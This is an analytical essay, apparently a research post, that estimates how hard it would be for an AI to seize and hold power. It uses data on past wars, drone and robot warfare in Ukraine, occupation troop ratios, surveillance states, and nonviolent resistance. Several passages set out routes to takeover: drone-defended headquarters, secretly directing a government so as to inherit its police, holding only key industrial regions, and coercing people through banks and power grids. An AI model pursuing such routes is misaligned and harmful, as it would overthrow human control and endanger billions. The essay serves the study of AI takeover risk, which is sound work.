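The answer depends largely on which species are counted. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out shortly after humans arrived, so counting only humans gives a rate of 50 per cent. Freitas-Groff also divides this rate by the eight species of great ape, because the other seven caused no known extinctions, which gives 6 per cent. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.1 per cent. He calls the work rough and invites readers to adjust it.

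His figures for control also do not measure takeover against human wishes. One comes from the share of work that machines could automate, which people might hand over willingly and take back later. None of the six classes consists of wars, so the estimates do not test whether an AI could win one.

The weaker side won 30 per cent of the wars in Arreguín-Toft's sample, but that figure is a poor guide to the chances of an AI that starts out weaker. Those victories usually came from outlasting an invader, whereas an AI would have to conquer. By one count, the weaker side started only eleven of the wars. Arreguín-Toft's examples of such attacks, by Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973, aimed at limited gains and not at ruling the stronger country.

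No side in past wars could also copy its best general a million times, and none would have stopped functioning if its enemies had stopped running the power stations. Adding more human wars to the dataset would make the average more precise, but we still wouldn't know which of these differences matters more.

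## Current wars: how far drones and robots replace soldiers

Arreguín-Toft's data end in 1998, before any army used cheap drones in large numbers. The best current evidence on how much of a soldier's work machines can do comes from the war in Ukraine. Both armies rely on drones for much of their fighting, and Ukraine also sends ground robots on tens of thousands of missions a month. Outsiders can rarely check these figures, and most come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in making their technology look good.

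### How much of the killing drones do

Ukraine's General Staff estimates that 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or badly wounded in September 2026. Drones caused 32,739 of these casualties, or 71 per cent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Higher figures often measure something other than casualties. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, credits drones with 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, as Thomas reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), but a strike may not kill or wound anyone.

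Even the 71 per cent figure may overstate the drones' share relative to other weapons. Ukrainian units earn points, which they exchange for equipment, for kills they can prove on video, and drones film their own attacks, unlike mortars. Jajcay (2025) reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone, had already hit.

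Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, and he kept count of what happened to them. FPV drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles and usually crashes into the target, where they explode.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
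| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | about 3% |
| Lost to radio interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Other failures, such as crashes and dead batteries | up to 10% |

At this rate, a hit took 2.3 sorties on average. A quarter of the drones also had faults and could not take off, so the team had to unpack about three for each hit. The success rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent once Jajcay included missions that the team had to decline because of weather, jamming or technical trouble. Few of the drones could see at night, and wind, rain, snow or fog could ground them all.

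One team's tally from 2024 and 2025 may not be typical of late 2026. Both armies now also steer some drones through fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, but the cable can snag and roughly doubles the price of a drone with a 10 km range. In any case, an army can accept a weapon that usually fails if each attempt costs about $500 and doesn't risk a pilot's life. Fedorov claims that video confirmed 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*.

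### The people behind a strike

Drones may cause most of the casualties, but they still take many soldiers to operate. An FPV attack usually starts with a reconnaissance drone that finds the target and keeps it in view. Its crew may have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment and can't move quickly. The attack team then prepares the explosive charge, tests the control system and waits for a free radio frequency, sometimes for half an hour. The cheapest drones have no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator watches the video and tells the pilot where to turn. Sometimes another drone hovers between the team and the target to relay the signal. Each FPV drone in the air therefore needs at least two people, in addition to the reconnaissance crew and everyone who digs shelters, charges batteries and brings up more drones.

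Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes much of this work in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), which draws on visits to Ukrainian units. FPV pilots must stay still while they fly and need a connection with almost no delay, so they work fairly close to the front, where the Russians try to find and kill them. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes a Russian unit, Rubicon, that locates drone crews by their antennas and has destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. Such attacks force pilots farther back, which shortens their reach. Most FPV kills happen within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions.

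An AI that replaced the pilots and navigators could fly many drones at once. Watling saw that Ukrainian operators could find far more targets than they could hit, so flying more drones could greatly increase the number of strikes.

### How autonomous the machines are

Last-stage guidance is the simplest form of autonomy in use. With "pixel lock", the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone through the final seconds, even if the radio link fails. Pilots were unenthusiastic about it in August 2025. One experienced commander told Watling that his crews would never use it while they had a video feed, because it made most attacks much less effective. It worked best against air defence systems, antennas and other drones, whose outlines are fairly regular.

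Some larger drones fly to a target without a pilot or a satellite signal. They navigate by comparing the ground below with stored terrain data, tracking their movement by camera and measuring their own acceleration. Ukrainian units told Watling that these drones had a low success rate and were easy to intercept. They are still useful in large numbers because they reveal where the air defences are and use up the defenders' missiles.

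Drones that coordinate with one another are rarer. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that only a few models can fly as a swarm, and that the feature costs extra. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that Rubicon also attacks with swarms, but these may be groups of drones whose human pilots planned for them to arrive together.

These limits may not last. The judgements about pixel lock are more than a year old, and Horowitz, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, lists greater autonomy among the improvements that have helped Ukraine since. Some of the remaining human control is also there by choice. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian robot unit, says in *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) that a human must always make the final decision, because a machine might malfunction or mistake a friend for an enemy. An AI trying to take over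 would not insist on a human decision, though malfunctions would be a concern for it too.

If an AI steered its drones from a distant data centre, an enemy could cut them off by jamming, just as Russian jammers cut off Jajcay's. To avoid this, the AI would have to put enough of its skill on a chip in each drone, which would make the drones more expensive.

### Robots that carry supplies

A ground robot's driver can be much farther away than an FPV drone's pilot, because the robot moves more slowly. During a two-second delay in the video, a robot travelling at 15 km per hour moves about 8 metres, which a driver can usually cope with. An FPV drone flying at 100 km per hour would cover about 55 metres in that time and probably crash. Ukrainian drivers therefore work from the brigade's rear. The robots wait 2 to 5 km behind the forward positions, with a repair team dug in near them.

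Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), which cites the Defence Ministry. The number of formations using them rose from 67 in late 2025 to 167 the following spring, according to Dagens's *Robots take the lead in Ukraine's latest battlefield move* (2026). But the number of Russian casualties that the ministry attributes to drones rose much less, from 29,572 in January to 32,739 in September, according to *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026).

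That pattern makes sense because the robots mostly carry things. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. If a soldier can carry 30 kg, moving 300 tons on foot would take about 10,000 trips, so the robots do a great deal of work that once exposed people to attack. Yet 300 tons a month is only about 10 tons a day, which one large truck could carry if it could survive the drive. Trucks still bring the supplies most of the way.

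Robots often don't survive their missions. When one Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days, the Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him back after a 64 km trip. Reliable survival rates are hard to find. For example, Artan, a Ukrainian military intelligence unit, announced that its robots moved more than 41 tonnes and rescued 45 soldiers in the summer of 2026, but did not disclose how many robots took part (LondonLovesBusiness, *The machines taking the bullets*, 2026).

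### Robots that fight

Zinkevych says that in the summer of 2025 his unit, NC13, became the first in history to storm a position and take prisoners using only robots and drones. Two Russians surrendered without a shot. Kottasová and colleagues call the claim hard to corroborate. In April 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced that unmanned machines alone had taken a position, possibly in the same operation, but officials did not say where it happened or how long it took. Surrenders to robots seem to be rare. Months later NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to its robots, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

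Robots have also killed soldiers who did not surrender. Near Dobropillya in eastern Ukraine, operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad hiding in buildings, as Noone describes in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (2026). If each machine had its own operator, the attack took five operators to kill five soldiers, plus the people who armed and repaired the machines. The operators were much safer than infantry would have been, but the attack may not have needed fewer people.

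In a larger attack, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots towards Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe thinks the defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Losing 28 robots is easier to bear than losing 28 soldiers. But a bigger attack would also give the defenders more targets, and one failure can't show whether more robots would have overcome the defenders.

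The best-known case of a robot holding ground also comes from NC13's corps, which says that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days with light maintenance and a recharge every two days. But stopping attackers on one approach is easier than controlling a town. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at RUSI, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. Robots also have trouble with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can.

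### Do the machines reduce the number of soldiers?

Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the same corps, says that infantry now perform only 10 per cent of the tasks they did before drones became widespread. The corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. That target comes from an enthusiast for robots, but the front line has become emptier. Watling found Ukrainian infantry in positions of two or three people and seldom saw many of them fighting in one place. As an illustration, one three-person position every 300 metres along the whole 1,200 km front would put only 12,000 soldiers on the forward line at any moment.

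The armies behind that line are much larger than they were before the invasion. Shortly before it began, the United States estimated that Russia had massed up to 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin claimed that more than 700,000 were at the front. Zelensky put Ukraine's own army at 880,000 in January 2025, more than three times its size before the invasion. The two armies with the most experience of drones have not been able to shrink. This doesn't prove that drones increase the need for soldiers, because the war also became longer and larger than Russia had planned, and Ukraine might have needed even more people without drones.

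Part of the reason is that many soldiers have changed jobs rather than gone home. Robots replace the porters and stretcher-bearers who used to cross the most dangerous ground, and one robot driver can move far more than one porter can. The pilots, navigators, mechanics and signallers have mostly moved from the trench to a dugout or command post farther back. Watling expects a company carrying out an attack to need a battalion of supporting units. With a typical company of 120 soldiers and a typical battalion of 600, that is five supporting soldiers for each soldier in the attacking company.

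Drones also kill so many soldiers that armies need more people to replace them. If Russia loses 46,000 people in a month, it has to find that many to keep its army the same size. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia is ready to call up about 300,000 people in 2026 and another 300,000 in 2027 if necessary.

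Ukraine's drones have only partly made up for its shortage of infantry. Watling reports that recruitment shortfalls left gaps in the defences, and Russian soldiers slipped through in groups of two to five, under sheets that hid them from heat-sensing cameras. He concludes that infantry still hold the ground and urges Ukraine to recruit many more people. His research predates the rapid growth in ground robots during 2026, so the need for soldiers may have fallen since, but probably by far less than the 90 per cent that Biletskyi's remark might suggest.

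An AI with the same equipment could replace more people in the rear than at the front, because many of those who moved to the rear now work at screens. As with the Predator, the physical work would still need people.

### Attack and defence

Drones have so far made it harder to take ground. They can spot and strike almost anything that moves within about 20 km of the front. A Ukrainian military spokesman says Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. An attacker has to leave cover and bring supplies across the exposed zone, while a defender can stay underground. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that drones have caused extremely heavy losses in massed assaults and made armoured breakthroughs less likely. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that Russia has become much better at precise strikes but struggles to turn them into breakthroughs.

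Attackers can still succeed by suppressing the defender's drones. The best Ukrainian assault units spend days mapping a sector, cutting its supply routes with mines and drones, and wearing down its defenders. They prefer to attack in bad weather and jam the enemy's drones, although the jamming interferes with their own. Tanks, artillery and infantry then carry out much of the attack. Two Ukrainian commanders told Watling that units lose 5 to 10 per cent of their force in successful attacks of this kind, and up to 50 per cent in failed assaults that do not use these methods, though these figures come from a small sample. Russia has had local successes too, and one Ukrainian unit suffered 80 per cent casualties from FPV drones in four days without seeing a Russian soldier.

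Long-range drones favour the attacker more clearly, because they can do damage without taking ground. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, Middle Eastern countries fired $4 million missiles to shoot down $50,000 drones. But defences can improve quickly. In 2022, nearly 70 per cent of Ukraine's Western GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets, but in 2025 often only about 8 per cent did, according to Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Jamming was an important cause. An AI with a new weapon might therefore have the greatest advantage in its first attack, before its opponents had learned to counter it.

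The defender's advantage would make it difficult for an AI to conquer one country after another with a robot army, at least if those countries had their own drones. The same advantage could also protect an AI, because a belt of drones would make the headquarters that Karnofsky imagines easier to defend. Governments that hesitated to bomb the headquarters might lose many soldiers trying to capture it, though they could first cut the roads and power lines to it, as Ukrainian units do before an assault.

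## Occupation records: how many people it takes to hold a population

An AI that had defeated or captured the world's armies would still have to make several billion people obey. Military planners' rule of thumb is that this takes about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The reasoning comes from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), in which James Quinlivan, an analyst at the research institute RAND, argued that the size of the force needed depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas. Security personnel have to stay where people live, to protect those who cooperate and to cut the guerrillas off from those who would help them.

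He compared the combined numbers of soldiers and police, local and foreign, across several operations. The table's last column applies each density to a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Same density worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after 1945 | 2.2 | 18 million |
| United Nations mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 | 18 million |
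| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 47 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 54 million |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 164 million |
| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | about 20 | 164 million |

According to the World Bank, the world's armed forces have roughly 27 million members, including many paramilitaries. A force of 164 million would be six times as large. If police average about three officers per 1,000 people, they add another 25 million. An AI that controlled every soldier and police officer on Earth would have a force of some 52 million, or 6.3 per 1,000 people, which is between the densities in Punjab and the Dominican Republic.

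The forces with low densities in the table had modest aims or faced a quiet population. The force in Germany kept public order and fought the black market in a defeated country, at about the density of ordinary American policing. The UN force in Cambodia had no real ability to coerce anyone. The campaign in Punjab suggests that brutality may not save manpower. It took 115,000 people, even though human rights groups accused the security forces there of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions.

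### From a comparison to a rule

Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and said that enough troops were necessary for success but did not guarantee it. The US Army adopted the figure of 20 per 1,000 as a benchmark in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual, during the war in Iraq. A joint manual left the number out in 2009, and by 2014 the revised manuals had dropped all such ratios, according to Small Wars Journal. The foreword to *Troop Density*, McGrath's historical study of seven operations, had already warned that the figure rested on "questionable assumptions".

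These ratios depend on who is counted. Malaya's 20 per 1,000 includes about 40,000 British and Commonwealth soldiers and 71,000 police in a population of 5.5 million, but not the 210,000 members of the Home Guard, many of whom were part-time or unarmed. Including the Home Guard raises the ratio to 58, while counting only the British and Commonwealth soldiers lowers it to about 7.

Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule on 171 campaigns since the First World War in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011). Forces that were larger relative to the population did somewhat better, but he found no threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or any other density, above which success became likely. Another statistical estimate, from American defence research, also shows a gradual increase, from a 50 per cent chance of success at 16 per 1,000 to 75 per cent at 40.

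The Dupuy Institute instead measured the number of counterinsurgents per insurgent in 83 conflicts since 1945. Governments with more than ten per insurgent nearly always won, though some won with fewer. By this measure, the force an AI needs depends on how many people fight. If one person in 1,000 took up arms, the world would have 8.2 million insurgents, and outnumbering them ten to one would take 82 million troops. If one in 10,000 did, it would take 8.2 million troops. The two rules give the same troop number only when two people in every 1,000 are fighting.

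The figure of 164 million is therefore not a minimum, but policing the whole world by force would still take at least tens of millions of guards, and perhaps hundreds of millions if resistance were widespread. Foreign troops also need relief. If soldiers serve six-month tours with only a year between them, the whole army has to be three times the size of the deployed force. Quinlivan calculated that keeping more than ten troops per 1,000 residents in just one city of a million people could occupy about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions.

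A robot that patrolled around the clock could replace about four guards, so 41 million robots could do the work of 164 million guards. If those robots broke down as often as the illustrative fleet described earlier, which needs one human technician for every five robots, they would need about 8 million technicians. To hold the world this way, an AI would first need a far larger robot industry than exists today.

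### Why most occupations fail

Troop numbers matter less if people accept the occupier. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 completed military occupations since 1815 and judged each by whether it secured the occupier's interests for long enough to justify the cost. Seven mostly succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen mostly failed. Six of the seven successes began around the end of the Second World War.

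He explains the failures by a conflict over time. An occupier needs years to achieve its aims, but the longer it stays, the more resentment it causes, and its own public grows tired of the expense. Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, a summary of his later book on 26 cases, describes the same paradox. Edelstein names three conditions that can buy time:

- The population believes it needs the occupier's help, usually because war has wrecked the country.
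- The occupier and the population fear the same enemy, as Americans, Germans and Japanese feared the Soviet Union.
- The population believes the occupier's promise to leave and hand power to a local government.

The evidence for the first condition is fairly strong for such a small sample. Occupations succeeded in five of the seven cases where people wanted help rebuilding, and failed in eleven of the thirteen where they did not need it. But these conditions tended to occur together after 1945, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

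An AI might meet the first two. After a pandemic or a long blackout, many people would welcome whatever restored the electricity, and an AI could offer protection from a hostile state or another AI. The promise to leave would be the hardest to make believable, since an AI that had taken over would presumably mean to stay. To the extent that past occupiers failed because their voters lost patience, though, their record understates an AI's prospects.

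### What armoured armies don't hear

A robot army would also have to tell resisters apart from everyone else, and mechanized armies have a poor record at this. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so much less often in the twentieth, and armies with more vehicles per soldier were more likely to lose. They argue that soldiers on foot learn who the insurgents are because they buy food locally and talk to people, while soldiers who live on large bases and travel in armoured vehicles learn much less, so they raid the wrong houses and make new enemies.

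Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which patrolled largely on foot around Mosul, had better relations with residents and faced less violence than the heavily armoured 4th Infantry Division. But the 4th Division's area included Saddam Hussein's home region around Tikrit, where residents were likely to be hostile however the Americans patrolled. The worldwide statistics have a similar weakness, because nationalism, radio and outside support for rebels all spread during the same decades as motor vehicles. The statistics also describe each state's army as a whole, which may differ from the units it sent to fight the insurgents.

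Later work has not settled the question. Van Wie and Jacob Walden used the rotation of American and British units through Iraq to compare different kinds of force in the same war. They conclude that what commanders do with their troops has to be considered alongside how mechanized the troops are. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, used civilian deaths in armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016 to test whether armoured forces strike more blindly. He found no relationship between the number of armoured vehicles a government had per soldier and how many civilians it deliberately killed, but rebels facing more heavily armoured governments did kill more. Mehrl argues that armour makes an army better at fighting but worse at gathering information, and that these effects cancel out in the government's own killings. He would also have found no relationship if both effects were small.

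An army of robots would be the extreme case of this isolation, because the robots would have no neighbours or relatives in the town they patrolled and would not socialise there. The army could compensate only if it got the same information from phones, cameras and payment records, or from local people who worked for it.

### Ruling through the police who are already there

The strongest evidence against the density rule comes from the Second World War. Edelstein leaves out wartime conquests because the conqueror usually meant to stay. Peter Liberman studied them in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which covers German rule in western Europe, Japan's empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe, among other cases. He found that ruthless conquerors could make large profits from modern nations, which many scholars had thought too nationalistic and economically complex to exploit. Industrial societies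 are rich, and their people depend on wages, rations and railways that a central authority can control. The offices that tax and police a country in peacetime can also do so for an occupier.

In mid-1942 there were fewer than 3,000 German police in occupied France, while the French police and gendarmerie numbered about 100,000. French officers arrested some 13,000 Jews in Paris over two days that July. At the height of the occupation, France handed over a third or more of its national output to Germany. In Denmark, where the king and government at first stayed in place, roughly a hundred German officials supervised the administration of nearly 4 million people.

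France had about 40 million people, and the German and French police together numbered 2.6 per 1,000, little more than an ordinary peacetime force. The German police alone numbered less than 0.1 per 1,000. At that ratio, an outside power could supervise 8.2 billion people with about 600,000 of its own personnel, provided that tens of millions of local police and officials kept working for it.

These figures leave out the German army, which had many more men in France than the police did. Some guarded railways and towns, and others were resting or waiting for an Allied invasion, but the French knew that these troops could be called on. In Norway, Germany kept more than 300,000 troops among 3 million people, or over 100 per 1,000, largely because it feared a landing. The size of the garrisons therefore reflects the threat from outside as much as the work of controlling civilians.

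Cooperation also depended on who seemed to be winning. French resistance grew after 1942, when Germany was losing ground and had begun conscripting French workers for its factories. In September 1944 the Germans, who no longer trusted the Danish police, disbanded the force and deported about 2,000 of its officers. An analysis of counterinsurgency published by the U.S. Army finds that a force needs fewer people overall when a larger share of them are local. That advantage lasts only as long as the local recruits stay loyal, as the British also learned in India.

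In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that the occupation would take several hundred thousand troops. The deputy defense secretary called the estimate "wildly off the mark". A ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 people would have meant 500,000 for Iraq's population of 25 million. The United States and its allies had about a third of that number, and in May they dissolved the Iraqi army, which could have reduced the need for foreign troops. This put several hundred thousand trained men out of work. At the peak of the American reinforcement in 2007, the combined force reached about 20 per 1,000, counting Iraqi troops and police, and violence then fell sharply. But tens of thousands of Sunni fighters had also changed sides and were being paid by the United States, so the fall in violence is weak evidence for that ratio.

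Afghanistan's army and police had about 300,000 members on paper in 2021. They collapsed within weeks as American forces left, along with their air support and the contractors who repaired Afghan aircraft. Many units surrendered without a fight once they expected the Taliban to win. An occupier that relies on auxiliaries has to keep them paid, supplied and convinced that it will win.

An AI that took over a working government, or secretly directed one, would inherit its police much as the Germans inherited France's. Most officers would keep getting orders from the same superiors and might not know that anything had changed. If they found out, they would have less reason to stay than French officials, who could at least tell themselves that Germany needed a functioning France.

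### Watching people and stopping them

Automated surveillance could replace many of the people who watch a population. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million. Even without ordinary police, that was more than 16 per 1,000 inhabitants, close to the density in Malaya. Much of the work was opening letters, transcribing phone calls and writing files, which software can now do for an entire population. Informers are harder to replace when people avoid phones and talk only to those they trust.

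China has gone furthest in combining cameras with people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues matched government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after protests, and those that had bought more saw fewer protests later. To test whether the technology caused the decline, the researchers looked at good weather, which makes protests more likely, and found that it had less effect in places with more facial recognition. The study shows that surveillance helps a state that already controls its territory, but not that cameras can replace police.

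In Xinjiang, where surveillance of the Uyghur minority is most intense, the authorities hired people and installed cameras at the same time. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found from official job advertisements that the region sought 90,000 to 100,000 police and security staff in about a year from the summer of 2016, or around four extra staff per 1,000 people in a population of about 24 million. Many of them staffed thousands of new street-corner police posts, close enough together for officers to reach any incident within minutes, and many were Uyghurs. The state evidently wanted officers nearby to act on what its cameras showed.

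Detection and response are different tasks, and better sensors help much more with the first. The number of guards busy at any moment is

incidents per hour × hours per incident × guards per incident.

Suppose a city of a million people has ten incidents an hour, and each occupies ten guards for three hours. The city then needs 300 guards on duty to respond. If people across the city act together and cause 1,000 incidents an hour, it needs 30,000, or 30 per 1,000 inhabitants, even if cameras spot every incident instantly. Surveillance reduces the number of guards needed mainly by eliminating pointless patrols and letting the authorities arrest organizers before an uprising begins. It can also deter people who know that the state will identify them later, but only if they expect to be arrested.

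Israel's barrier around Gaza failed to stop Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. The barrier, completed two years earlier, had cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely controlled machine guns along about 65 km. Hamas used small drones to bomb the cameras, communication towers and guns, then broke through the fence in dozens of places. Soldiers who watched the screens had reported suspicious training for months, but senior officers did not believe Hamas would launch a large attack. Several hundred soldiers were guarding the border that morning against thousands of attackers, and reinforcements took hours to reach some villages. The attackers killed about 1,200 people. An AI would probably take its own warnings more seriously, but it could still lose its cameras, and it would still need forces close enough to respond.

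An AI that controlled banks, phone networks and electricity could punish people without sending guards, by freezing a person's account or cutting off a district. This would take little effort and would be frightening in a society that had given up cash. It would work less well on people who shared food and money, and badly on those who operated the networks, because they could undo it.

### An occupier that does not need the people

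Nearly every occupier in these records wanted something that only a living and fairly orderly population could provide, such as taxes, coal, labour or a stable border. That need limited how much the occupiers could destroy and gave the population some bargaining power. An AI with robots to run its industry would not have that need, and the density figures would not apply if it were willing to drive people away, let them starve or kill them.

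German rule in Poland and the occupied Soviet Union is the closest wartime comparison. German forces shot or starved millions of civilians, yet partisan movements grew, partly because people had little to lose by fighting. Germany wanted to keep the farmland, the railways and many of the workers, so its troops had to stay spread across the territory, where partisans could attack them. An AI that didn't want to keep these things could stay behind its defences.

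An AI could also hold only the places it needed. If the mines, power stations and chip factories that kept it running lay in regions with 1 per cent of the world's people, it would have 82 million inhabitants to control. At 20 guards per 1,000 inhabitants, it would need 1.6 million guards, fewer than China's army, navy and air force have now. Today those industries are scattered across dozens of countries and depend on ships, roads and suppliers in many more, so an AI could not yet secure them by controlling only 1 per cent of the world's people. Even if it could, the other 99 per cent would be outside its territory, with their own governments and most of the world's weapons, unless the AI had already dealt with both.

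## Civil resistance data: what the governed can withhold

People who cannot defeat a ruler's forces can still refuse to work for him. The best-known account of why this can succeed is by the American political scientist Gene Sharp, who argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that rulers get all their power from people who obey them, work for them and enforce their orders. Brian Martin's essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* calls this the consent theory of power, though the consent may be no more than passive acquiescence.

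Sharp lists six sources of a ruler's power, and people can withdraw each of them:

- Authority is the belief that the ruler has a right to command. It goes when people stop believing this or transfer their loyalty to a rival government.
- Human resources are the people who obey and help. Strikes and mass disobedience reduce their number.
- Skills and knowledge belong to particular people, such as engineers and administrators, so losing a few of them can do great damage. They can also stay at work and do the job badly.
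- Intangible factors, such as the habit of obedience, weaken when disobedience becomes widespread.
- Material resources include money, transport and communications, which strikes and boycotts can cut off.
- Sanctions are the ruler's means of punishment. They fail if soldiers refuse orders or if workers in arms factories strike.

Losing one source of power tends to weaken the others. When people stop cooperating, the ruler needs more police to make them work, but the police may be losing confidence in him too. Violence against peaceful crowds can also turn his own troops, the public and foreign governments against him, an effect Sharp calls "political jiu-jitsu".

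In Serbia in 2000, for example, President Slobodan Milošević refused to accept that he had lost an election. About 7,500 miners at Kolubara then stopped digging the coal that fuelled roughly half of the country's electricity. He sent police to break the strike, but thousands of local people came to support the miners and the police did not use force. Crowds took over parliament the next day, and Milošević soon conceded.

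Sharp adds that people have to refuse together. A ruler can punish individuals one at a time, so resisters need unions, churches or other organizations that can act independently of the ruler. An AI could use surveillance to stop such organizations from forming, and if it ruled in secret, people might not know whom to resist.

### Counting the campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), the largest early test of whether unarmed resistance succeeds, covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of them sought to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

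Many movements were hard to classify. The African National Congress in South Africa, for example, used both strikes and bombs. Stephan and Chenoweth classed a campaign as violent if it used significant violence, and they judged each campaign by the year it peaked.

They also acknowledged that their sample probably leaves out nonviolent movements that governments crushed early, because few people record protests that end quickly. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) describes an earlier search in which Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 South American campaigns missing from the sample. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for including cases.

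Failed nonviolent campaigns missing from the dataset are unlikely to explain the whole gap in success rates. They would have to outnumber all the nonviolent campaigns in the dataset to bring the nonviolent success rate down from 53 per cent to the violent rate of 26 per cent. Many failed violent campaigns are missing too, because the main source for violent campaigns was a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

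It is harder to show that nonviolence caused the higher success rate, because nonviolent movements may have faced weaker governments. In their 2011 book, also called *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for such differences, but only 134 campaigns had enough data for the two fullest analyses. Of these, 21 of 50 nonviolent campaigns (42 per cent) and 23 of 84 violent ones (27 per cent) succeeded. Dworschak found that adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main results.

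One extra failure lowers the nonviolent success rate only from 42 to 41 per cent, but it matters a great deal because one of the two analyses barely met a loose test of statistical significance and the other did not meet it. However, these analyses compare campaigns of similar size, and Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolence works largely by attracting more people, so the analyses may understate its effect.

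*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reports that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misreported some results and concludes that the data give no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage. It adds that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026 and released a working paper in August, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, which is listed on Erica Chenoweth's website.

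This dispute is about whether peaceful campaigns do better than armed ones. It would be more useful for people facing an AI to know what allows unarmed people to defeat a government that has all the tanks.

### The 3.5 per cent rule and the recent decline

Chenoweth also popularized the claim that no government had survived a challenge in which 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. That would be about 11 million people in the United States or 287 million worldwide. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) calls this a tendency, not a law. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population joined, and most successful movements never reached 3.5 per cent. *The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025) asks under what circumstances so many people could protest. If crowds of that size form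 mainly when a government is already weak, reaching the threshold may show that a movement is winning more than it helps the movement win.

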